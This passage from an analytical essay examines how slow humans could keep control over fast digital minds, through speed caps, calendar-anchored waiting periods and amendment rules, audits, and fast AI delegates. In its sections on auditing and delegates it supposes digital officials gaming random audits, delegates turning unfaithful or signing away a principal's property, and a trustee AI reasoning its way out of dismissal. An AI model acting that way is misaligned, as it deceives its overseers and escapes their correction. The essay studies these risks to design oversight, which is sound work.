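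His notes are explicitly rough, and in the second half he tries to strengthen the argument he criticises. He describes a scenario in which people come to prefer AI advisers that play down the long-term danger. They dismiss those who use more truthful advisers, and adopt beliefs that justify giving AI more control. More information would not help if people did not want to hear it. Legal ownership may not guarantee control either. Much of the British government acts in the name of a king who does not direct it.

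The argument that gradual change leaves time to respond depends on the change being gradual for humans. A transition that seemed slow to the digital minds carrying it out could be over within days on the human calendar. Davidson's point works well if disempowerment moves at the pace of hiring, construction or human elections, but it is much weaker for changes that digital minds can make among themselves, such as rewriting the rules that govern human shares. He suggests that AIs thinking more than a hundred times faster than humans could help to solve the problem, which would turn the speed difference to humans' advantage if those AIs were trustworthy. *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* criticises the tendency to leave the whole problem to future AI.

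Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the gradual scenarios of Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes the problem worse but neglect feedback that would slow it down, such as human resistance. People who expect to lose may organise, strike or demand new laws. Expectations can have large effects even when they are wrong, as when customers who fear that a bank will fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Jedlička thinks fear of advanced AI could therefore cause a sharp break in social life before the technology arrives.

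Humans can respond to a change they expect before it happens. They could demand protections years before fast digital politics began, when a five-year delay would still feel like five years to everyone. Once digital politics was under way, human protests would begin long after the decisions that provoked them. But acting early would mean legislating before people knew what the problems were, which is one side of Collingridge's dilemma. It might also start a conflict that digital minds would otherwise have avoided.

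### What humans could measure

Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital, as well as how many major corporate decisions AI systems make and how much money they spend without supervision. For government, they suggest tracking the complexity of legislation, AI's role in courts and security forces, and whether democratic procedures still change outcomes. These measures could reveal a trend but might not show whether it was harmful. Complex laws may protect humans well, and an AI that makes a decision may be carrying out its owner's wishes.

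*Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with fully autonomous AI. If those mixed teams win more work, but their output reflects human values less well than that of all-human teams, important work could drift away from human values while people still appeared to be in charge. Researchers could watch for this by comparing the two kinds of team on the same tasks. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) suggests tracking small losses of control with methods like those used to forecast trends over time, because humans may otherwise miss these losses until they have given up their authority.

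Human institutions' ability to check would also need monitoring. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) assumes that institutional capacity erodes by 8% a year, which would halve it in a little over eight years. The rate is an assumption based partly on studies of what organisations forget when they outsource work, not a measurement of AI's effect on government. Governments could test it with regular exercises in which officials handle difficult cases without AI.

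The most useful indicators for a woman who lives on her investments would measure things that directly affect her. Human auditors could record what share of human claims digital institutions pay in full and on time, and how often human complaints succeed compared with similar digital ones. They would have to start before digital politics sped up, to establish a baseline.

Human auditors could detect a change by checking a random sample of records instead of reading every one. Suppose digital institutions normally pay 99% of valid claims, and auditors check 100 of these claims at random each day. If they raise an alarm whenever four or more are unpaid, they will get a false alarm about once every 54 days. If the true payment rate drops to 95%, they have a 74% chance of noticing on the first day and a 93% chance of noticing by the second. At *s* = 1,000, those two days are five and a half subjective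 years for the digital minds, and humans would then need more time to understand the problem, agree on a response and act.

Digital officials might also learn which claims the auditors check and pay those promptly while neglecting the rest. Auditors could reduce this risk by sampling real claims after the institutions have dealt with them, but they would only find problems in the kinds of claim people still make. If a court ruled that humans could no longer claim a certain payment, and they stopped applying for it, the payment rate could remain at 99%. The auditors would also need to compare the total that humans received with what the original agreement promised them.

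## Speed caps, waiting periods and amendment rules tied to the human calendar

Humans who cannot keep up with digital politics could try to slow it down. A cap on clock speed would limit how fast digital minds think. A mandatory waiting period would let them think at any speed but delay when a new rule takes effect. Humans could also insist on an amendment rule that requires human voters to confirm any change to a protection at a later election. Waiting periods and amendment rules of this kind are calendar-anchored, meaning they set delays in calendar time that faster thinking does not shorten.

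### A cap on clock speed

A speed cap would slow everything in politics that consists of thinking and talking, including planning a coup and reinterpreting a law in court. If a society capable of *s* = 1,000 accepted a limit of *s* = 10, the woman of thirty who lives on her investments would need her property to stay protected for 500 subjective years instead of 50,000. At Caplan's 0.5% risk per generation, her chance of losing it within fifty calendar years would fall from near certainty to 9.5%.

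Extra copies could undo part of the slowdown from a speed cap. The computing power a mind needs is roughly proportional to its speed, so the hardware for one mind at *s* = 1,000 could run a hundred minds at *s* = 10. Suppose that preparing a new law takes one subjective year of work, and that copies can divide up 90% of it but the rest must be done in sequence. A single mind would finish in under nine hours at *s* = 1,000 and in 36.5 days at *s* = 10. A hundred copies at *s* = 10 would need about four days, so the cap would slow the work about elevenfold instead of a hundredfold.

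Copies could also do some of the sequential thinking in advance. Ten yes-or-no votes can turn out in 1,024 ways, and 1,024 copies could each plan for one outcome, so nobody would have to stop and think between votes. Twenty votes would take more than a million copies, so the method soon becomes too expensive. A government could also limit the number of copies, but Hanson thinks this would need strong global coordination and surveillance that is hard to manage.

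Whoever enforced the cap would have to know what every large computer was running. A chip's clock rate does not reveal a mind's speed, because an engineer can make the mind faster by spreading it over more chips. Electricity use is easier to see from outside, but one mind at *s* = 1,000 might use about as much as a hundred at *s* = 10. For language models, there is no agreed way to measure *s*. A limit on tokens per second would give developers a reason to build models that do more reasoning between tokens.

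Bostrom and Shulman accept that society will need to monitor privately owned computers if they can house digital minds. They suggest a digital inspector with full access that would report any crime and then forget the inspection. Its code could be public so that anyone could check how it worked. They also warn that cryptography might make some things easier to hide. If inspectors took a month to find an illegal data centre running minds at *s* = 1,000, those minds would already have lived 82 subjective years, compared with ten months for minds that obeyed the cap.

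### Capping speed in one country

If only one country capped speed, it might lose fast minds to its neighbours, since a mind can be sent abroad as a file. The loss of output could be modest if Hanson is right that speed adds little to growth. Negotiations would be a bigger problem. In a week of talks, a rival's negotiators at *s* = 1,000 would have 19 subjective years to prepare their arguments, compared with ten subjective weeks for the capped side.

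The debate about slowing AI development gives some evidence of what happens when a leading country slows down alone. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese AI is six or seven months behind American AI, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if Chinese companies could not learn from American work. If American companies held back each new model for another six months, Chinese companies would have six months' less progress to learn from, so the gap might hardly change. Limiting American companies' computing power would shrink the lead more, but probably not eliminate it.

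Lifland, Halstead and colleagues similarly argue in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) that if American models were less capable, Chinese companies would gain less by stealing them or by training their own models on the outputs. But this is reassuring only about rivals that depend on the leader. If a country already had minds at *s* = 1,000, they could keep thinking a hundred times faster than a capped neighbour's minds without needing anything from that neighbour.

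### Waiting periods

A waiting period gives humans time to respond to a decision before it affects them, so it has to be longer than the full time they take to respond. Ninety days would have been long enough for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, but not for the official report on the flash crash. Humans would also need the power to block the decision, because otherwise they would only learn about their losses earlier.

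A fixed waiting period does not limit how many changes digital minds can make, because many changes can be pending at once. A legislature at *s* = 1,000 that passed one law per subjective month would pass 12,000 in a calendar year. With a ninety-day wait, about 3,000 would be pending at any time. Humans would have time to respond to any one of them but not to read them all, so the rule would also have to limit the number and length of pending changes.

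A wait has a much stronger effect when each step has to be in force before the next can begin. If a step takes time *d* to prepare and then has to wait for time *w*, the number of steps per unit of time is

rate = 1/(*d* + *w*)

Faster thinking can bring *d* close to zero, but the rate still can't exceed 1/*w*.

Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve future AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, recommends that the law require 60 to 90 days. If each new version had to help build the next, a 14-day wait would lengthen Anthropic's recent release cycle from about 70 days to 84, and a 90-day wait to 160. If automation cut the 70-day cycle to one day, the 14-day wait would lengthen it to 15 days. The company could do other research while it waited, so these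 figures are upper limits on the slowdown.

Most obviously, digital legislators could repeal a waiting period, so it would have to apply to its own repeal. They might also declare an emergency to avoid it. Waiting could also hurt humans if they needed a new protection quickly. A rule could let changes that help humans take effect at once, but someone would have to decide which changes qualify.

### Delays on stock exchanges

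Stock exchanges have deliberately slowed trading in several ways. The American exchange IEX sends incoming orders through a coil of about 38 miles of optical fibre, which delays them by 350 millionths of a second. This gives the exchange time to update its prices before a fast trader can exploit an old one. A mind at *s* = 1,000 would experience this delay as about a third of a second. IEX handles only a few percent of American share trading.

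In a batch auction, an exchange collects orders for a short time and then matches them all together, so arriving first brings no advantage. Large markets can work this way. Taiwan's stock exchange matched orders every five seconds until March 2020, when it switched to continuous trading. Aquilina and colleagues' estimate of what speed races cost investors suggests that batching could bring real savings, though they did not observe an exchange switch to batch auctions.

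Trading halts have a mixed record. In March 2020, American markets stopped for 15 minutes on four separate days after prices had fallen by 7%. None of those falls reached 13%, the level that would have caused a second halt. The halts may have helped, but nobody can know what would have happened without them. China had a much worse experience in January 2016, when it introduced a 15-minute halt after a 5% fall and an early close after a 7% fall. The market closed early twice in the first four trading days, the second time less than half an hour after opening. Traders seem to have rushed to sell before they lost the chance, and regulators abandoned the system that night.

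A waiting period for laws could set off a similar rush. If a digital legislature voted to cancel human-owned shares after ninety days, investors would stop buying them within minutes. The woman would still legally own her shares for three months, but she might not be able to sell them at any price.

Exchanges can enforce their delays because every order has to pass through their machines. Humans would need a similar point of control over digital laws, such as a share register, run by human officials, that does not apply any new rule until its waiting period ends. Without one, digital officials could act on a new rule immediately.

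### Amendments that wait for an election

Several countries already require an election before a constitutional amendment can be completed. Sweden's parliament has to pass the same text twice, with a general election between the votes. Norway, Denmark, Finland and the Netherlands have similar rules, with various additional requirements. In a society with digital minds, the rule would have to require approval by human voters or their representatives, counted separately from the votes of digital minds.

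If the two votes are four calendar years apart and each amendment has to wait for the one before, a society can make at most 25 successive amendments in a century, however large *s* is. In fifty years the woman would face about 12 confirming votes instead of thousands of digital elections. The risk of repeal at each vote could be as high as 0.9%, and her protection would still have a 90% chance of surviving all 12. That risk is about a thousand times what she could accept at each digital election.

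The limit applies to the sequence of amendments but doesn't restrict how much each one can change. A single amendment could replace the whole constitution or abolish the election requirement, after which digital minds could continue at their own speed. The limit also doesn't cover court rulings. The table assumes that courts rule on the protection once per subjective year and that each ruling has a 99.9% chance of leaving the protection's meaning intact.

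| Speed-up factor *s* | Most successive amendments in a century | Subjective wait between the two votes | Chance that the meaning survives the courts until the second vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 4 years | 99.6% |
| 10 | 25 | 40 years | 96% |
| 100 | 25 | 400 years | 67% |
| 1,000 | 25 | 4,000 years | 1.8% |

At *s* = 1,000, the text would be safe from amendment for four calendar years, or 4,000 subjective years, but its meaning would probably change in that time. Digital minds who could not amend a law for so long would also have a strong reason to reinterpret it. To prevent this, any ruling that narrowed a human protection could be subject to the same delay, with the old meaning in force until a human court confirmed the new one.

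The wait between the two votes can also be shorter than it looks. Under *The Instrument of Government of Sweden*, the government may call an extra election, which takes place within three months. The votes can fall close together around a regular election too. In spring 2022, parliament approved an amendment allowing limits on terrorist groups' freedom of association, and it confirmed the amendment that November, two months after the election. Norway's parliament cannot be dissolved early, which removes one way to shorten the wait. To protect the delay, humans would have to control the election date themselves or fix it in advance.

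Human voters might not be reliable guardians either. Most might own few shares and agree to cancel hers in return for a payment. At *s* = 1,000, digital minds would have 4,000 subjective years in four calendar years to prepare a campaign to persuade them.

### Whether amendment rules matter

*Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (Ginsburg and Melton, 2015) found that a country's amendment rule predicts constitutional change less well than its "amendment culture", meaning shared attitudes about whether amendment is desirable. This casts doubt on the political scientist John W. Burgess's 1890 claim, quoted in *Constitutional Rigidity and Amendment Rate*, that the amending clause is "the most important part of the constitution."

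They measured this culture by how often the country had amended its previous constitution. *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?* points out that on this measure American culture is "fossilized", because nobody amended the Articles of Confederation. A serious weakness of the measure is that countries often keep the same amendment rule when they replace a constitution, so the earlier amendment rate may partly reflect the rule. Tarabar and Young (2019), in *What Constitutes a Constitutional Amendment Culture?*, instead used surveys of national culture, covering up to 128 constitutional periods in 54 countries. They also report that measures of how hard a constitution is to amend often fail to predict its amendment rate.

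These findings do not show that a calendar delay would fail at high speed. Human societies rarely want a long series of amendments that each depend on the last, so requiring an election between votes seldom stops them. Norway has made hundreds of changes under such a rule, often several at once. A digital society at *s* = 1,000 might want thousands of successive amendments in a century, and the limit of 25 would then matter a great deal. Supermajority rules could matter less, because copies of the same mind would agree easily.

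Whether digital minds obeyed the limit would still depend on culture. Elkins and colleagues found that constitutions tend to end sooner when they are harder to amend, and few human constitutions have been as hard to amend as one that allowed a change only every 4,000 years. Digital minds might replace such a constitution outright. They would have less reason to if only changes to a few protections for humans had to wait for human elections and they could change everything else at their own speed.

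### Votes by speed or by calendar year

Counting human votes separately avoids the difficult choice of how to weight human and digital votes in a single count. Speed-weighted voting, which Hanson considers feasible, is attractive mainly because nobody gains votes by making copies if the cost of running a mind is proportional to its speed. An owner can use the same hardware to run one mind at *s* = 1,000 or a thousand minds at human speed, and the total number of votes is the same.

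The opposite approach gives every mind one vote per calendar year, however fast it runs. This keeps a few very fast minds from outvoting humans but rewards anyone who makes many slow ones. The table shows a hypothetical electorate of 1,000 humans and a group of digital minds that all run on a fixed amount of hardware. It leaves out the storage needed for the digital minds' memories.

| Digital minds on the same hardware | Human share if votes depend on speed | Human share with one vote per mind per calendar year |
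|---|---|---|
| 1 at *s* = 1,000 | 50% | 99.9% |
| 1,000 at *s* = 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 million at *s* = 0.001 | 50% | 0.1% |

With speed-weighted votes, humans' share of the vote would still shrink as digital minds acquired more hardware. Hanson adds that this system requires intrusive monitoring, presumably because ems would have a reason to overstate their speed or to run faster only at election time. One vote per calendar year would require less information about speed but would need strict control of copying. Bostrom and Shulman argue that once someone can mass-produce minds that support any cause, society must either regulate their creation or give up the principle of one person, one vote. They would allow the law to limit the political power of illegally made copies.

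### What slowing costs digital minds

A mind held to *s* = 10 instead of *s* = 1,000 would lose 990 subjective years in every calendar year. It might live those years later if it never died and its hardware lasted, but if its owner deleted it after one calendar year, the loss would be permanent. The spare hardware could run ninety-nine other minds at the same capped speed, which would keep the total amount of digital life the same but would not help the slowed mind. If felt duration does not matter in itself, as Mogensen argues it may not, the loss would be smaller, but the mind would still have fewer thoughts, friendships and projects in the same year.

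Bostrom and Shulman suggest that AIs may deserve compensation for restrictions that protect the public, especially once society no longer needs such strict safety measures. People could save copies of the AIs' states so that the AIs could be compensated later. Under a speed cap, humans could promise each capped mind extra running time after the cap ended. But after ten calendar years at *s* = 10, humans would owe each mind 9,900 subjective years, and the minds would have to trust a promise that might take decades to fulfil.

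Amendment rules tied to the human calendar would let digital minds run at full speed but make them wait a very long time to change a rule. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions faced with AI to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. Digital minds at *s* = 1,000 would wait far longer, with 4,000 subjective years between human elections held four years apart. That is enough time for forty complete em careers, so a mind could spend its entire working life under a harmful rule without one chance to change it. This makes it particularly hard to avoid the question of whether one generation has the right to bind later ones. A rule that restricted only how digital minds treated humans would be easier to defend than one that also fixed how digital minds treated one another.

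### Whether people can agree to slow AI

No one has yet had to decide how fast digital minds may run, but in 2026 people argued about how fast companies should develop AI. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. *Pacing the Frontier* said that the necessary tools did not yet exist and that every company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

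In September, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Companies would give independent evaluators the same kind of access employees have, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democracies would seek agreements with authoritarian governments. He thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of powerful AI. He argues that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well. Anthropic committed to the first step, but Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination between companies would need government support to be legal.

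President Trump rejected the idea. CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026) reports him saying that the country needed only a "SMART PRESIDENT". Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, explains that Trump sees AI as a contest with China, and judges Congress too divided to pass major safety legislation before a serious incident. The White House has since set up a channel with China for reporting AI incidents and published an accord that recommends steps similar to embedded evaluators, but neither measure limits speed.

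In November, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing laws that would include speed limits on AI systems improving themselves, though he still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes critics who think this is too weak, and Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* argues that tests and audits may have little force, and that companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their trade secrets. Inspectors enforcing a speed cap would face the same resistance.

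International agreement has been even narrower. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that six countries and ten AI companies signed a declaration supporting independent testing, early warnings and shutting down systems that go wrong. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, and it is unclear how anyone will enforce it.

Some companies have accepted inspection and short delays of their own choosing, but no major power has accepted a binding limit. Anthropic's 14-day wait, which the company says may grow, is less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei recommends for everyone. This fits the employees' claim about competitive pressure. Digital minds at *s* = 1,000 would have stronger reasons to object to a delay, since 14 days would be 38 years to them. Humans would probably find it easiest to pass a speed limit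 before digital minds could vote, but those minds would then live under a limit none of them had accepted.

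## Fast AI delegates acting for slow humans

Speed caps and waiting periods protect humans only while digital minds obey them. The other main remedy is to let digital politics run at full speed and give humans fast delegates. A delegate is an AI system that thinks at digital speed and has authority to watch, argue or decide for a slower person. Suppose digital legislators at *s* = 1,000 spend a subjective month, or about 44 minutes of calendar time, debating whether to cancel human-owned shares. The woman who lives on her investments might sleep through the debate, but her delegate could read every draft, answer the arguments and look for allies.

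### The strategy-stealing assumption

The hope that humans could keep their influence this way rests on an idea that Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) took from the mathematics of games. In the board game Hex, an extra piece never hurts the player who owns it. If the second player had a strategy that always won, the first player could make any opening move, then follow that strategy and win. The two players can't both win, so the second player has no such strategy.

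Christiano, who works on AI alignment, supposes that humans could similarly copy an AI with different goals. If it found a way to gain long-term influence, humans with the same resources could have their own AIs do the same for them. Money, hardware and allies help with almost any goal, so humans could gather them now and decide later how to use them. A group that starts with 60% of the resources should end up with roughly 60% of the influence. Humans would start from a strong position in Hanson's scenario, where they own most of the wealth, but a person who owns nothing would have little reason to expect influence on this argument.

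Humans' AI delegates cannot successfully copy the strategies of other AIs if they are slower, less capable or unfaithful. Copying can also fail because humans have bodies. Digital minds could threaten to poison the air, and humans could not answer with the same threat because they need the air to breathe.

Readers of the essay also objected that people make mistakes about what will help them, and that a delegate that respects those mistakes will lose ground to a rival that makes none. Christiano replied that he had in mind broad instructions, such as to make money for someone and keep that person in control of it. Such instructions leave nearly all the detailed decisions to the delegate.

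### Monitors, advisers, negotiators and voters

How far a human has to trust a delegate depends on its job.

| Role | What it does | Discretion it needs | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Reads laws, rulings and payment records | Which changes to report | She hears of a threat too late |
| Adviser | Explains, forecasts and recommends | What to include and how to put it | She makes a bad decision that she believes is her own |
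| Negotiator | Makes and accepts offers | Wide, within limits she has set | It commits her to a bad deal |
| Voter | Casts her vote | Very wide, if there is no time to ask her | Her vote supports something she opposes |

Bostrom and Shulman suggest "guardian" AIs that help people judge arguments made by other AIs. They think society might have to require people to use one when dealing with extremely persuasive systems. A guardian that blocked messages would need more discretion than one that attached warnings, because its user would never see the blocked messages.

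An AI adviser that cannot act can still influence the person who does. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman uses Covid-19 as an example of how much trustworthy AI advisers could help. He thinks they could have persuaded governments to spend far more on vaccines and shown leaders which rules were delaying the trials. Officials who followed sound but unpopular advice could have cited it in their defence. He also understands why people would be suspicious, since anyone who asks ChatGPT how to regulate OpenAI has reason to doubt the answer.

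One test is to score an adviser's forecasts. At *s* = 1,000, a forecast about the next subjective year of digital politics can be checked after nine hours, so within about two weeks the woman could see how forty successive forecasts had turned out. That record would be weak evidence of whether the adviser could foresee the next fifty calendar years.

AI negotiators have to accept or refuse offers while the people they represent are asleep. A person could forbid her negotiator to sell her house, but limits written in advance cover only the bargains she thought of.

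In *Reimagining Democracy*, Bruce Schneier (2025) asks how people would feel about a device in their pocket that voted for them "thousands of times per day", using preferences it inferred from their behaviour. A legislature at *s* = 1,000 that held three votes per subjective day would hold 3,000 per calendar day, so a human who wanted to take part would need something like this device. Schneier also describes "liquid democracy", in which people lend their votes to representatives they choose, perhaps a different one for each subject, and can take them back at any time. Being able to take a vote back helps only if the voter notices that the representative has misused it.

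### Following instructions or using judgement

Political theorists use "delegate" more narrowly, for a representative who does what constituents want, and call one who follows his own judgement a trustee. Edmund Burke told the voters of Bristol in 1774 that he would betray them if he gave up his judgement for their opinion. By 1780 he had lost so much of their support that he gave up the seat. At *s* = 1,000, six years of growing disagreement would take just over two calendar days.

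The political theorist Hanna Pitkin argued in *The Concept of Representation* (1967) that a representative has to act independently in the interest of the people they represent, but should not be persistently at odds with those people's wishes without a good explanation. A fast delegate could meet this standard only if its principal had time to hear the explanations.

Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, tested both approaches on language models. They had GPT-4o invent a hundred American voters, then asked four models to vote for each of them. In the delegate condition, the model predicted how the voter would vote. In one version of the trustee condition, it scored from 0 to 100 how well the voter would fare after a "yes" and after a "no", in each of the next six five-year periods. If *uₜ* is the score for period *t*, the total for each option is

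*U* = Σ *αᵗuₜ*, with *t* running from 0 to 5

The trustee chose the option with the higher total. An *α* near 1 gives the distant future almost as much weight as the present.

On contested questions, trustees that weighted the future heavily moved towards the answers the models gave when they had no voter to represent. Agreement with those answers rose from 57% to 72% for Claude Sonnet and from 63% to 83% for GPT-4o. Average support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92%. The shift was largest for Republican and low-income voters.

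On topics where experts agree, trustees voted more in line with the expert view. Support for restricting carbon emissions, for example, rose from 75% to nearly 100%. But the models' own opinions matched the experts' on all of these topics, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the trustees used good judgement or voted for what they already favoured. The voters were also fictional, and the models are now old.

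Fulay and colleagues found trustees least faithful on questions without expert consensus, and a fast society would keep producing such questions. A trustee might even conclude that its principal, on careful thought, would not want to dismiss it. A delegate should obey a dismissal literally, however much discretion it has on other matters.

### One review a day

With one review a day at *s* = 1,000, a delegate acts for about 2.7 subjective years before anyone checks its work.

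Voters already trust representatives for that long. US House members serve two-year terms and senators serve six-year terms. But voters can follow the news throughout a term and hear from the representative's opponents, whereas the woman would have to judge a whole term every evening, about 18,000 times in fifty years. To check on her delegate once per subjective day, she would have to do so every 86 seconds.

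The table is based on the assumption that the delegate makes 20 important decisions per subjective day. The human spends eight hours a day reviewing decisions at five minutes each, so she can review 96 a day.

| Speed-up factor *s* | Delegate's time between daily reviews | Important decisions per calendar day | Share she can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 day | 20 | 100% |
| 10 | 10 days | 200 | 48% |
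| 1,000 | 2.7 years | 20,000 | 0.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 2,700 years | 20 million | 0.0005% |

Random checks are much better at catching frequent bad decisions than a single disastrous one. At *s* = 1,000, if 1% of the delegate's decisions were bad and she picked which ones to check at random, she would have a 62% chance of finding at least one bad decision on the first day. If the delegate betrayed her in a single decision that day, her chance of finding it would be about 1 in 200.

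The delegate could ask her about the most serious decisions. If it asked ten questions a day and she took five minutes to answer each, it would wait 50 minutes, or 35 of its 1,000 subjective days. That is a small share of its time, but any one answer might come too late. A vote that stayed open for a subjective week would close in ten minutes, and her night's sleep would last 11 subjective months.

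### Saved states, rival delegates and reserved decisions

She could restart her delegate every day from a saved state that she had approved. Suppose the delegate has a 0.1% chance per subjective year of becoming unfaithful and staying that way. At *s* = 1,000, this would happen after one calendar year on average, and without restarts she might never get a faithful delegate back. With daily restarts, it would still happen about once a year, but each episode would end within a day. That could still be long enough for the delegate to sign away her property.

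Like a restarted treaty enforcer, the delegate would depend on whoever briefed it, probably the version it replaced. Bostrom and Shulman point out that attackers could experiment on exact copies of a mind to learn how to manipulate it. If the delegate began every day in the same state, a trick that worked once might keep working.

Restarting could wrong the delegate too, since each restart would erase 2.7 years of its memories. Bostrom and Shulman hold that an AI capable of informed consent should not have to work without giving it. They also suggest letting an earlier saved state of a mind judge later changes and veto them. The delegate could then keep its experience, but the earlier version might not understand a successor that had lived centuries longer.

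A second remedy is to have rival delegates check one another. Shulman suggests that political opponents each train an AI to predict events accurately, then compare the answers. If the opponents' systems agree, an outsider has some reason to believe them, just as there is reason to believe scientists of different religions when they agree about dinosaurs. Bostrom and Shulman add that people without technical knowledge could rely on someone they trust to check a system.

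Suppose any irreversible step needs the approval of three delegates, all restarted daily. With the same 0.1% risk per subjective year, each has a 0.27% chance of becoming unfaithful on a given day. If their failures are independent, the chance that all three fail on the same day within fifty years is about 0.04%. But if one failure in a hundred has a cause that affects all three, such as a flaw in shared training data, the chance is 39%. A few delegates with separate origins could therefore be safer than many similar ones. Agreement between delegates is also better evidence about facts than about wishes, because three honest systems could all correctly predict what a treaty would do and still misjudge whether she would want it.

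The third remedy reserves some decisions for humans, such as selling a home, giving up a vote or changing a delegate's instructions. This works only if digital institutions have to wait for the human's answer, so it still depends on calendar-anchored rules, which delegates might seem to make unnecessary. Digital minds could also avoid the restriction by splitting one large decision into many small ones that don't need human approval.

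### How well models represent individuals

To follow a person's wishes, a delegate has to know them. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) cites a widely known early result in which AI agents based on interviews with 1,052 Americans reproduced the participants' survey answers 85% as accurately as the participants themselves did two weeks later. That research became Park, Zou and colleagues' *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), whose current version uses a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5.

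An AI interviewer spoke to each person for about two hours. The model then predicted that person's answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey, without access to those answers.

| Basis for the prediction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Demographic facts about the person | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
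| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

The best simulation was 92% as accurate as people's own later answers, but always guessing the most common answer would score 75% on the same measure. The simulation therefore closed two-thirds of the gap between that baseline and people's own later answers.

Detailed information about a person made the simulation more personal. When the model had only demographic facts, its answers matched those of a generic simulation, one of nobody in particular, more often (75%) than those of the real person (61%). When it also had an interview and survey answers, it matched the person 73% of the time and the generic simulation 64%. A fifth of the interview provided most of the benefit.

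The interviews did not help with decisions about money. In five economic games with real payments, the combined simulation's average error was 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1. Predicting that everyone would make the average choice gave an error of 0.28, and people's own choices two weeks later differed from their original ones by 0.21. Park and colleagues attribute this to "hyper-rationality", meaning that the simulations chose the highest-earning option more often than people did. A negotiator built this way might drive harder bargains than the person it represents wanted.

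Errors in predicting individuals matter less in a large vote if they are random. Suppose 52% of a million humans support a proposal, and their delegates get one vote in five wrong at random. Measured support would fall only to about 51.2%, and the proposal would still pass. But if delegates turned one supporter in twenty into an opponent and made no mistakes the other way, support would fall to 49.4% and the proposal would fail. Delegates that run on the same model could easily share such a bias. Park and colleagues also found that simulated attitudes followed ideology more closely than real ones did, with an average correlation of 0.38 compared with 0.26. A parliament of such delegates would be more divided along ideological lines than the people it represented.

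Other researchers call such simulations "digital twins". *Twin-2K-500* (2025) built them from more than 500 answers from each of over 2,000 people, and the twins predicted people's answers 87% as accurately as people repeated their own. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) tested the twins on unfamiliar material by running new studies with the same people. It warns of "an illusion of personalization" and notes that twins had reproduced only about half of the experimental effects found in humans. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) adds that success on existing benchmarks does not show that twins can handle new concepts or future policies. The models may also have been trained on some of the classic test materials.

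A fast delegate would normally face new questions. A week after the woman's interview, 19 subjective years would have passed in the society at *s* = 1,000. On many issues, she would not have formed an opinion for her delegate to look up.

AI could also help humans agree on instructions for their delegates. In an experiment Google DeepMind published in 2024, a language model read a group's opinions, drafted a joint statement and revised it after the group criticised it. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. Participants still had to read and criticise the drafts, so this method would suit broad instructions that last for months better than daily votes.

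### Better delegates for richer people

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents traded real belongings on behalf of 69 of the company's employees. Each employee got $100 to spend and was interviewed, usually for under ten minutes, about what to buy and sell. The agents then bargained without asking anyone for approval. In the main run they agreed on 186 deals worth just over $4,000. One man's agent bought him the same model of snowboard he already owned.

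In two parallel runs, people were randomly assigned an agent running on either Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. People with Opus completed about two more deals on average than those with Haiku. For the same item, Opus earned $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer (the median price was $12). In one case, Haiku sold a broken folding bicycle for $38 and Opus sold it to the same buyer for $65.

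People with the weaker agent hardly noticed the disadvantage and rated their deals as fair as the others did. Of the 28 participants who had each model once, 17 preferred the results from Opus and 11 preferred those from Haiku, which is close to an even split. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect. The participants were volunteers from an AI company trading with colleagues, so stakes were low, but a person who cannot tell that her delegate is getting worse deals will not replace it.

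Speed would add to this inequality. A delegate at *s* = 10,000 would have 27 subjective years to prepare for a meeting the next day, while one at *s* = 1,000 would have 2.7. Governments could respond by giving every human a good public delegate, or by requiring both sides of a negotiation to use the same speed and model. People could also share a delegate. If the cost of running a mind is proportional to its speed, a million people could share one at *s* = 1,000, each paying a thousandth of what a human-speed mind costs. A shared delegate would help against threats they all faced, but it could not take sides when their interests conflicted.

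Some of the work may not need an expensive model. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a system small enough to run on a laptop that correctly predicted the direction of differences between groups 84.3% of the time, compared with 82.9% for Claude Opus 5 and 80.9% for Opus 5.5. On new questions, however, its predicted distributions of answers were further from the real ones than those of either larger model. A delegate built on this system would therefore be weakest on new questions, which are the kind a fast society would produce most.

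### Delegates that drift

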